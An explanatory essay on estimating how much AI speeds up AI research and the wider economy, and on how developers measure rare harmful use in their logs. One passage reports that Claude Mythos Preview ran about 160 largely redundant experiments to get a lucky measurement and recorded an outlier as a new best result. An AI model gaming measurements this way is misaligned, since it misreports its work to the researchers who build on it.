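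People can also intervene less because they are paying less attention. Anthropic says that for a year its staff have been correcting Claude and taking over from it less often, even on the hardest tasks. Better models are probably the main reason, since they improved so much on fixed tests over the same period. But someone who supervises ten agents will notice fewer of each agent's mistakes than someone who supervises one, and may find the rest a week later when an experiment gives strange results. A company could check for this by recording how often staff later redo or undo work that an agent finished without help.

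### A shared list of tasks

The claim that AI leads 26% of research is clear only if readers know what the other 74% contains. Epoch AI proposes that AI companies use a common list of research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US catalogue of occupational tasks that Anthropic used to sort conversations. O*NET itself is too vague for this purpose. Its closest occupation to AI researcher has 15 tasks, and one of them, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

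The first version of Epoch AI's task list has more than 60 tasks in six categories, which correspond to parts of the research cycle. Each category has inputs and outputs. For "Run", for example, the inputs might be a benchmark and the software needed to use it, and the output might be a set of results. "Run" is divided into monitoring runs, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping models available to customers, each of which contains more specific tasks. Epoch AI considered organizing the list by training stage instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times.

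The level of detail in a task list can change the result as much as the ratings do. Suppose AI leads two of the ten tasks on a list, or 20%. If someone splits one of these two into planning, writing, testing and documenting code, and AI leads all four, it now leads 5 of 13 tasks, or 38%. Epoch AI tried to split a task only if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also used finer divisions for tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to use a new training method on a larger model, because people disagree about how soon AI will do them. If AI is weak at these tasks, the finer divisions lower its share of the list.

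Anthropic believes that other companies could reproduce its index with their own data, according to Campbell. But if each company built its own list, the difference between a share of 26% at one and 15% at another might only reflect how they divided the work. A common list would remove this problem, though companies would still need to agree on weights and on how to apply the rating scale. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". It judged how far current AI automates each task, whereas Anthropic based its ratings on records of how its staff worked.

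The list could also help fill in the missing speedups. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about the uplift they get on each task and sorting internal usage logs by the same tasks. A company that did both could replace the assumed speedups for AL3 and AL4 with the researchers' own estimates, although these would have the weaknesses of any survey.

Any list of current tasks will go out of date. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write summary memos, as human researchers do, if they can share findings another way. An index that still included the memos could then stay below 100% after AI had taken over all the work that mattered. AI might also make progress by methods that don't resemble human research, and that work would be missing from the list.

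## From faster tasks to a faster company or economy

Automation levels and time savings factors describe individual tasks. Every company also has work that AI barely speeds up, such as meetings, so its overall gain is smaller than the gain on the tasks in its logs. The size of the difference depends on how people divide their time between the two kinds of work, and on whether the data on that division comes from before or after they had AI.

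### Two ways to average a working day

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a job becomes faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, used the idea in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer brings limited gains. If $s$ is the share of pre-AI working time that goes to the tasks AI speeds up, and $f$ is the time savings factor on those tasks, the overall speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/f}.$$

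Suppose a researcher used to spend half of an eight-hour day coding and half in meetings, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The coding now takes one hour instead of four, so the whole day's work takes five hours instead of eight, which is 1.6 times as fast.

The example from METR (2026) also has equal hours of coding and meetings and a fourfold speedup, but it gives 2.5, because its coding hours are hours spent with AI. If $r$ is the share of time spent on the faster tasks now, the overall factor is

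$$(1-r) + r f.$$

The researcher could now finish the work they did before AI 1.6 times as fast. Today's work would have taken them 2.5 times as long without AI. These figures apply the old-task and new-task baselines to a whole day. The two formulas agree when each uses the right share of time for coding. Coding by hand would take 16 of the 20 hours in METR's example, or 80%, and Amdahl's law with $s = 0.8$ also gives 2.5.

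The gap between the two widens as AI improves.

| Speedup on coding | Half the time went to coding before AI | Half the time goes to coding now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 50.5 |

If meetings took up half of the workday before AI, a coding tool can make that day's work at most twice as fast. The figures in the right-hand column have no such limit, because someone can keep filling four hours a day with coding that would have taken weeks by hand. An AI developer that relies on usage logs will tend to get figures like those in the right-hand column.

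Inside a company, work also passes from one person to another, and a slow step can limit the total more tightly than Amdahl's law suggests. Suppose engineers write 10 changes a day and reviewers can check 12. If AI lets the engineers write 40, the company still ships only 12 a day, a gain of 20%, until it finds more reviewers or lets AI do some of the reviewing. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own code reviews.

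### From chats to national productivity

Anthropic used the time estimates from its 100,000 chats to calculate how much AI could raise productivity across the US economy. It relied on Hulten's theorem, under which a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by about that gain multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. For example, a 10% gain in an activity with a 2% share raises total productivity by about 0.2%.

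Anthropic's version covers every task in every occupation. Write $w_o$ for occupation $o$'s share of all US wages, $\tau_{oj}$ for the share of its working time that goes to task $j$, and $f_{oj}$ for the time savings factor on that task. The increase in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, is then

$$\Delta \ln P = \sum_o w_o \sum_j \tau_{oj} \ln f_{oj}.$$

The wage shares come from official statistics, while Claude estimated the time shares, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Anthropic assumed no gain on tasks that didn't appear in the chats.

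Anthropic assumed that the US would take ten years to adopt AI fully, and estimated that AI would raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. That would roughly double the average rate since 2019 (1.8%) and add about 20% to productivity over the decade. A fivefold speedup on 11% of the country's paid working time would have the same effect. Software developers contribute 19% of the gain, and general and operations managers about 6%. Construction, restaurants and retail contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the chats.

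The formula's logarithm reflects an assumption about how people respond to a speedup. If coding becomes four times faster for the researcher who spends half the day on it, the formula gives a gain of $e^{0.5 \ln 4} = 2$, between the 1.6 of Amdahl's law and METR's 2.5. This is correct if the researcher still spends half the day coding, and so produces four times as much code, but each additional piece of code adds less value unless everything else increases too. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1.

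In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated the figure with a larger sample and different assumptions. It also used records from its API.

| Assumption | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Gains reduced for failed tasks | 1.2 (chats), 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest, and gains reduced for failures | 0.8 (chats), 0.6 (API) |
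| Workers move easily to the faster tasks (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, counting rare tasks too | About 5 |

The correction for failures multiplies each task's gain by its success rate. The overall success rate for chats was 67%, and 67% of 1.8 is 1.2. This treats a failed attempt as having no effect, although it can waste the user's time.

Slow tasks can limit the gains from faster ones. Teachers, for example, can prepare lessons faster with AI but still have to spend the same hours in the classroom. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula Anthropic describes gives the same answer as Amdahl's law within each occupation. The estimate of 0.7 to 0.9 is therefore for an economy in which every occupation keeps doing its tasks in the same proportions.

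The biggest change in the table is in the last row, which comes only from a footnote. In a sample of a million chats, Anthropic counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. It chose this cut-off because the result matched the earlier 1.8, so the larger sample doesn't independently confirm the original estimate. When Anthropic included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the result rose to about 5. People seldom bring Claude a task that appears 15 times in a million chats, and it seems unwise to assume that everybody in the country could do it several times as fast. But a task that appears 250 times isn't very different, and the estimate with the higher cut-off counts its speedup in full.

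The 1.8 depends on several other assumptions:

- Everyone in the US uses AI for every task in the data within ten years. If people use it for half of that work, the gain is about half as large.
- Models don't improve, and nobody gets better at using them. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, and it makes the estimate too low.
- Claude's estimate for a task holds every time anyone does that task, including all the times when people chose not to ask an AI.
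- Companies buy more equipment and software as their workers become more productive. Without this extra investment, Anthropic's estimate is about 1.1% a year.
- A chat that resembles a task in somebody's job shows that AI speeds up that job. Many of the education chats are help with coursework, so a student's revision may count as a faster teacher.

Anthropic presents the 1.8% result as an exercise, not a prediction. The estimate leaves out AI's effect on scientific discovery and the gains from companies reorganizing around AI, though reorganization produced most of the benefit of earlier technologies such as electricity. These omissions make 1.8% too low as a forecast for a decade of improving models, but they don't make it a more accurate estimate of what existing models could do.

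Businesses expect much smaller gains in the short run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. Even Anthropic's most pessimistic estimate is slightly higher, though executives may be slow to notice gains.

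### Why research speeds up less than researchers

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, a bottleneck that most office work lacks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. If researchers come up with ideas faster but don't get more chips, they have to delay testing most of the extra ideas or test them on a smaller scale.

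Some steps also can't proceed until a person acts. Anthropic describes a failure in which Claude Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best result. Somebody has to catch errors like this before other researchers build on them.

For this reason, Anthropic's safety threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, not of staff productivity. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so a company that doubles its pace by hiring people or buying chips has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast.

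In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that the fourfold productivity gain from its staff poll speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 2. This figure depends on its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic doesn't publish those estimates, or the ones behind its claim that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

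Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research contains an alternative calculation. He assumes that if researchers and computing power both became $X$ times as fast, research would too, and that the two combine as

$$\text{pace of research} = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is the speedup of the staff and $C$ is the increase in computing power for experiments. With $L = 4$ and no extra computing power, research is about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to training on more chips, which AI doesn't speed up in this calculation. Overall progress is therefore

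$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

times as fast. A doubling would need staff to be about 5.3 times as fast, compared with Anthropic's 40.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent on labour. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible as well.

| Exponent on labour | Overall pace if staff are 4 times as fast | Staff speedup needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
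| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

In this model, Anthropic's figure of 40 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, so a fourfold staff speedup would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.7, the same speedup would already have crossed the threshold.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "pace" means. Greenblatt calculates how fast research goes at a given moment and leaves out diminishing returns. Anthropic cites diminishing returns over time as one reason why doubling the pace would take much more than doubling productivity. When researchers work faster, they find the easy improvements sooner and each later one takes more work, so a speedup that doubles progress this month might not keep it doubled for a year. Greenblatt says the AI Futures Project, which publishes a forecasting model of AI progress, would put the required staff speedup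 at around 8, so Anthropic's 40 is high even compared with estimates from people who take these limits seriously.

The figure for staff speedup matters at least as much as the exponent. Greenblatt thinks the true speedup of Anthropic's staff was about 1.55, which in his model makes progress only 1.2 times as fast. That is close to the 15–20% that Amodei mentioned in February. So his formula is more alarming than Anthropic's only if the staff's answers are roughly right in the sense he has in mind, and he doubts they are.

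### The bend in capability scores

Anthropic also checked whether its models had started to improve faster. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on the same scale, so a model can get a score without being run on every benchmark. Exam boards use a similar method to compare students who took different papers. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and the company warns against comparing its scores with Epoch AI's public ones.

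The test for acceleration has four steps:

1. Plot the score of each Anthropic model that beat all of its predecessors against time.
2. Choose one of the recent models as a break point.
3. Fit one straight line up to the break and another after it.
4. Divide the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one.

A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means scores are rising twice as fast. Anthropic tried three break points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

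The ratios differ so much because each later line has very few models on it. When the break is at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on the score and timing of Mythos Preview. Timing alone can produce a bend. For example, if a new model scores 8 points higher than the one before, scores are rising at 48 points a year if the company announces it after two months, but at 16 points a year, about the old trend, if it waits six months.

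Mythos Preview's score is uncertain. Most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure its full ability, and Anthropic found that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used Claude to help convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump. His conversion may contain mistakes, since his score for at least one older model doesn't seem to match the public one. Changing units alone can't remove the bend, because stretching or shifting a scale changes both slopes by the same factor. If the bend is really smaller on the public scale, the cause must be the choice of benchmarks, and Anthropic's models may do better on the tests the company tracks internally.

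Anthropic treats the test mainly as a way to rule out acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI probably hasn't sped it up either. This works only if progress would have continued at its old rate without AI. If growth in computing power slowed while AI was making researchers faster, the two changes could cancel out and leave the rate of progress unchanged.

### Was it human research?

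Anthropic concluded, mainly from interviews, that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. The people behind the advances confirmed that they had made them without significant help from the models available at the time, which were less capable than Mythos Preview. Outside reviewers received some additional detail.

The interviews are good evidence about who had the ideas but weaker evidence about how much AI sped up progress, because AI can make an advance happen earlier without contributing to it directly. Suppose Claude fixed a researcher's broken training runs, and the researcher used the time saved to work out a better training method. The researcher could truthfully say that Claude had no part in the method, even though the company got it earlier because of Claude.

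Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check on how much of the bend in the trend AI could have caused. In Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, the median answer was a productivity factor of 2 and the mean was about 2.5. With an exponent of 0.55, these would make overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as with no AI. Even with an exponent of 0.7 and the mean answer, progress would be 1.6 times as fast. All of these speedups are below 1.86, the smallest of Anthropic's ratios. Staff also had some help from AI earlier in the trend, so AI's contribution to the change in slope should be smaller still. Unless the formula is badly wrong, AI could have caused some of the bend but not most of it.

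That supports Anthropic's conclusion about AI, but it doesn't show that human research accounted for the rest. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview is a single data point and could reflect an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training, which the company might be unable to sustain. Such an increase wouldn't count towards the threshold either, but it would matter for forecasts. A better training method can keep improving later models, while after a one-off increase in computing power, the next models would return to the old trend.

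Anthropic also argues that the slope is not evidence about what Mythos Preview can contribute, because any AI help in building that model came from its predecessors. Greenblatt replies that the opposite follows, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause an even larger one. He considers this a fairly minor flaw in Anthropic's argument, and it matters only if the earlier models did cause the bend.

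The next model showed little sign of a lasting acceleration. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic placed the model about 1 point above the trend for models through Opus 4.6, a difference within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same trend, or about five months ahead of it. But Anthropic's staff had very little time to use Mythos Preview to improve Opus 4.7. They first had wide access to it in late February, and Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 only nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. A fair test of Mythos Preview's contribution would require models that Anthropic developed with its help from start to finish.

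### When acceleration would sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without starting a runaway process, because the pace might slow again if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a different question from Anthropic's. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as AI systems being enough to keep speeding up AI progress, even if the company adds no staff or chips.

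The main feedback loop in their model has two links. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training, and a more capable model helps researchers to find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

$$\underbrace{\frac{g_A}{g_R}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\substack{\text{effect of capability}\\ \text{on research effort}}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\substack{\text{effect of algorithms}\\ \text{on capability}}} > 1,$$

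where $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of total research effort, including both people and computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The product exceeds 1 if the remaining term is more than $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it has been rising.

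The seemingly large gap between 9% and 15% depends on growth rates that nobody outside the companies knows well. Using other figures that Cunningham and colleagues mention, or plausible alternatives, changes the threshold substantially.

| Algorithmic efficiency each year | Research effort each year | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
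| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |

One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at 10 times a year. If that is right and research effort is only tripling, 9% is already enough. The last row is an invented case, but research effort may well be growing faster than it used to. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that means companies are putting in much more effort for the same rate of progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

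The 9% figure is no more reliable, because it depends on the same kind of staff reports as Anthropic's fourfold figure. If reported productivity rises from 1 to 4 while the index rises by 15 points, the compound gain is 9.7% per point. If productivity actually rises only to 2, the gain is 4.7% per point. The authors also note that surveys measure how much more productive researchers are, while the model requires the effect on total research effort. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming.

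An acceleration could also stop early if AI speeds up only part of the research. Suppose training a model needs two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. The arithmetic is the same for a researcher who spends half the day in meetings and the other half coding, and who now codes ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until most of the cost comes from the part that AI can't improve. Some parts also have limits on how much they can improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

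In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are less convinced that bottlenecks would prevent a runaway process. They add an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. The conclusion therefore depends on the speed of automation, which a simulation has to assume but usage data can help to measure.

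Even a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research inside a company might have little effect on the rest of the economy at first. It needs only the "narrow" abilities used to improve algorithms, and a computer can often check quickly whether a change to an algorithm worked. Running a hospital or negotiating a contract needs "broad" abilities, which may improve more slowly. A company could then report record progress on its research benchmarks while national productivity grew at its usual rate.

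AI companies could narrow down several of these numbers without revealing research secrets. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much of their research budget goes to people, experiments and running AI agents, and how fast each is growing. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the speed at which staff work speeds up research about 1.46 times, compared with 1.19 times if the exponent is 0.25, as Anthropic's figure implies. Doubling the number of researchers would probably help somewhat less than doubling their speed, but answers of 1.1 and 1.5 from managers would still support very different conclusions about how close their company is to the threshold.

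## Counting harmful use in a developer's records

The records that AI developers use to estimate productivity also contain conversations in which people try to harm others or are harmed themselves. Developers can estimate time saved by averaging over ordinary conversations, but harmful ones are so rare that developers first have to find them among millions of harmless ones. They usually want to estimate prevalence, the true share of conversations or users that show a given behaviour.

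### From raw traffic to a rate

To get a rate such as "one conversation in a thousand", a developer samples its traffic, runs an automated classifier on the sample, reviews what the classifier flags, and divides the remaining cases by some total. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, did this to measure how often Claude's answers might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions:

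1. They took a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. A small, cheap model (Claude Haiku 4.5) discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. It also discarded those in which the user showed malicious intent.
3. A larger model (Claude Opus 4.5) rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.
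4. The researchers compared the larger model's ratings with human labels on a test set, and checked how many relevant conversations the small model had kept.
5. They divided the number of conversations at each level by the total.

The most common severe problem was reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Because the second step removed malicious users, these are rates of possible harm to the user, and the study doesn't estimate deliberate misuse.

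### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

The choice of total to divide harmful use by can change the result more than any other step. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives most of its estimates both as a share of weekly ChatGPT users and as a share of messages.

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
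| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A rate of one message in 10,000 can still involve many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, and 0.07% of them is about 560,000 people a week. The user and message columns don't always count the same thing. For suicide, the user figure (0.15%) covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The gap would probably be wider if OpenAI had used one definition.

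In an invented example, 1,000 people use a chatbot every week, and each has ten conversations of ten messages. Each week, ten of these people have one harmful conversation, with two harmful messages.

| Denominator | Harmful cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 20 of 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Conversations | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Users in a week | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Users in a year, if the same ten people return | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
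| Users in a year, if it is ten new people each week | 520 of 1,000 | 52% |

Converting a weekly rate to a yearly one therefore requires knowing how often the same people come back. A company should count users if it wants to know how many people might need help, and conversations if it is hiring reviewers. For deliberate misuse, a count of users can hide large differences in volume, because someone with 500 harmful conversations counts the same as someone who asked one harmful question out of curiosity.

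### Correcting for classifier errors

Classifiers miss some harmful conversations and flag some harmless ones. Write $\pi$ for the true prevalence, $d$ for the detection rate (the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags) and $f$ for the false positive rate (the share of harmless conversations that it flags). The share of all conversations that it flags is then

$$p = d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi),$$

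and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p - f}{d - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models used as judges. The correction works only if the classifier does better than guessing, meaning that $d$ is greater than $f$.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a classifier with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The classifier flags 800 harmful conversations and 1,998 harmless ones. That makes about 2,800 flags, of which only 29% are right. Simply dividing flags by conversations would give 0.28%, nearly three times the true rate. The formula gives

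$$\pi = \frac{0.002798 - 0.002}{0.8 - 0.002} = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%, which is correct. But the developer has to know both error rates, and a small mistake about false positives ruins the estimate.

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20% | 0.10% (correct) |
| 80% | 0.25% | 0.04% |
| 80% | 0.30% | −0.03% |
| 60% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| 90% | 0.20% | 0.09% |

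The estimate becomes negative whenever the assumed false positive rate is higher than the share of flagged conversations, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Errors in the assumed detection rate matter much less here. Assuming a detection rate of 60% instead of 80% raises the estimate by a third, while raising the assumed false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points cuts it by more than half.

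The formula's denominator can also magnify errors when harms are hard to recognize. If a classifier flags 30% of harmful conversations and 20% of harmless ones, the formula divides by the difference, 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by ten points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases.

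### Finding out the error rates

Measuring a false positive rate of 0.2% to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 200,000 harmless conversations labelled by hand. Real calibration sets can be far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments were similar. The classifier was tested for false positives on 94 dissimilar pairs and got three wrong. With so few pairs, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. That much uncertainty may be tolerable when a large share of pairs are similar, but it would make the estimate useless for a behaviour found in one conversation in a thousand.

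Having people read a sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. In the example with a million conversations, reviewers who read 500 of the 2,800 flagged conversations would find about 143 harmful ones. Scaling up to all 2,800 gives 800 harmful conversations, and dividing by the 80% detection rate gives 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. Sampling error would put the estimate between roughly 0.09% and 0.11%. This method doesn't require knowing the false positive rate.

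The developer would still need the detection rate, which depends on the cases the classifier missed. Only 200 harmful conversations remain among the 997,000 without a flag, so reviewers would have to read about 5,000 unflagged conversations to find one. The developer can instead test the classifier on conversations already known to be harmful. These probably include too few subtle cases, since somebody had to recognize each one. The measured detection rate would then be too high and the estimated prevalence too low.

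*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that checked AI agents carrying out transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of records the judge flagged nothing, and a formula that starts from a flagged share of zero can't recover what the judge missed. As a rough illustration for judges of this sort, a flagged share of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 29% to 56%.

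Another approach is to sample likely cases heavily and everything else lightly, then weight each case by how many it represents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, takes samples of this general kind from its logs every day. A language model labels the sample, and the company estimates the share of viewed content that breaks its rules. It publishes the method but keeps the absolute levels confidential.

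Weighting is right on average, but for behaviour as rare as in the example, any single estimate is likely to be well off. If reviewers read one in ten flagged conversations and one in a thousand of the others, they would find about 80 harmful ones in the flagged group, representing 800. About four times in five, they would find none in the other group and estimate 800 in total. If they found one there, it would represent 1,000, and the estimate would be 1,800.

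A classifier's error rates can also change from one set of conversations to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a developer can reuse measured error rates for a different model only if the judge makes the same errors on both. A newer model may phrase harmful answers in ways the classifier doesn't recognize, and the measured prevalence would fall after the release even if harmful answers were just as common.

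### How reliable the published rates are

OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of these conversations, and that small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures. It also warns that later figures may not be comparable. But the post gives no sample size or classifier error rates, so readers can't apply the correction themselves.

False positives matter even more for a share of users than for a share of messages, because each user sends many messages and the classifier could wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and people send 100 messages a week, it will wrongly flag about 0.1% of people each week. That is more than the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. The problem would be smaller if OpenAI requires more than one suspicious message before it counts a user, which it may do.

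OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians, which should help with the definitions. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. Recognizing a crisis in a user's messages is a different task, but if experts also disagree about that, even the "true" prevalence depends on which experts the company asks.

Sharma and colleagues publish more about their classifiers, including that the small model kept almost 90% of relevant conversations. If it missed severe and moderate cases at the same rate, and the larger model made no mistakes, correcting for the missed conversations would raise the estimated rate of severe reality distortion from 0.076% to about 0.084%.

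Errors by the larger model could matter more. Over 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of the human rating, but that includes any moderate cases it rated severe. The sample contained about 1,140 conversations rated severe for reality distortion and at least 6,000 rated moderate. If the model had wrongly rated 600 moderate cases as severe, they would make up more than half of the severe ones. It may also have rated some severe cases as moderate, which would make the severe count too low. The study's confidence intervals cover only sampling error, which is tiny with 1.5 million conversations.

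The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the sample. If personal conversations had a rate of 8% and all others 1%, an increase in personal conversations from 10% to 20% of traffic would raise the overall rate from 1.7% to 2.4% without any change in Claude's behavior. Sharma and colleagues found that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had submitted feedback. They list a change in who gives feedback as one possible explanation and don't attribute the rise to any particular model.

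Most of the study's figures are for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs or actions, because transcripts rarely show what happened next. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found actual distortion of users' beliefs about reality in 0.048% of conversations and of their actions in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since people who regret something may never return to the chatbot to mention it.

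In 2026 OpenAI tried to forecast how often a model would give undesirable answers before releasing it. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer, has the new model write another, and uses a classifier to count the undesirable ones. After release it repeats the count on real traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tested this on about 1.3 million conversations and four models, and that for GPT-5.4 it fixed its predictions before looking at any usage data, so it couldn't adjust them to fit. This doesn't test the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier misses half of the bad answers before release, it will probably miss half of them afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. The method also reuses what people wrote to an older model, so it can't predict new kinds of request that a more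 capable model might attract.

Outsiders can survey users instead. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on deliberate secrecy by technology companies. It cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, of whom 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice. A survey like this covers every company's chatbot, while a developer's records cover only its own. But crises are far rarer than requests for advice. If OpenAI's rate applied, a panel of 1,000 people would include about one person with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to measure how often such crises occur.

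### What misuse case reports count

Deliberate misuse is harder to measure than distress, because people who misuse a model have a reason to hide it. The detection rate depends on how hard they try to hide it, which a test on known cases won't measure. Most of the public evidence on misuse therefore consists of case reports on operations that a developer found and stopped.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic says these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, and they can describe an operation in detail that a prevalence estimate lacks. They can't show how common such misuse is, and whether Claude made the harm more likely is a separate question.

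The absence of a case is also hard to interpret. Only one case involved Anthropic's more capable Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Stronger safeguards may have deterred or stopped misuse of these models, but there may also have been less misuse because fewer people used them, or the misuse may have been harder to detect.

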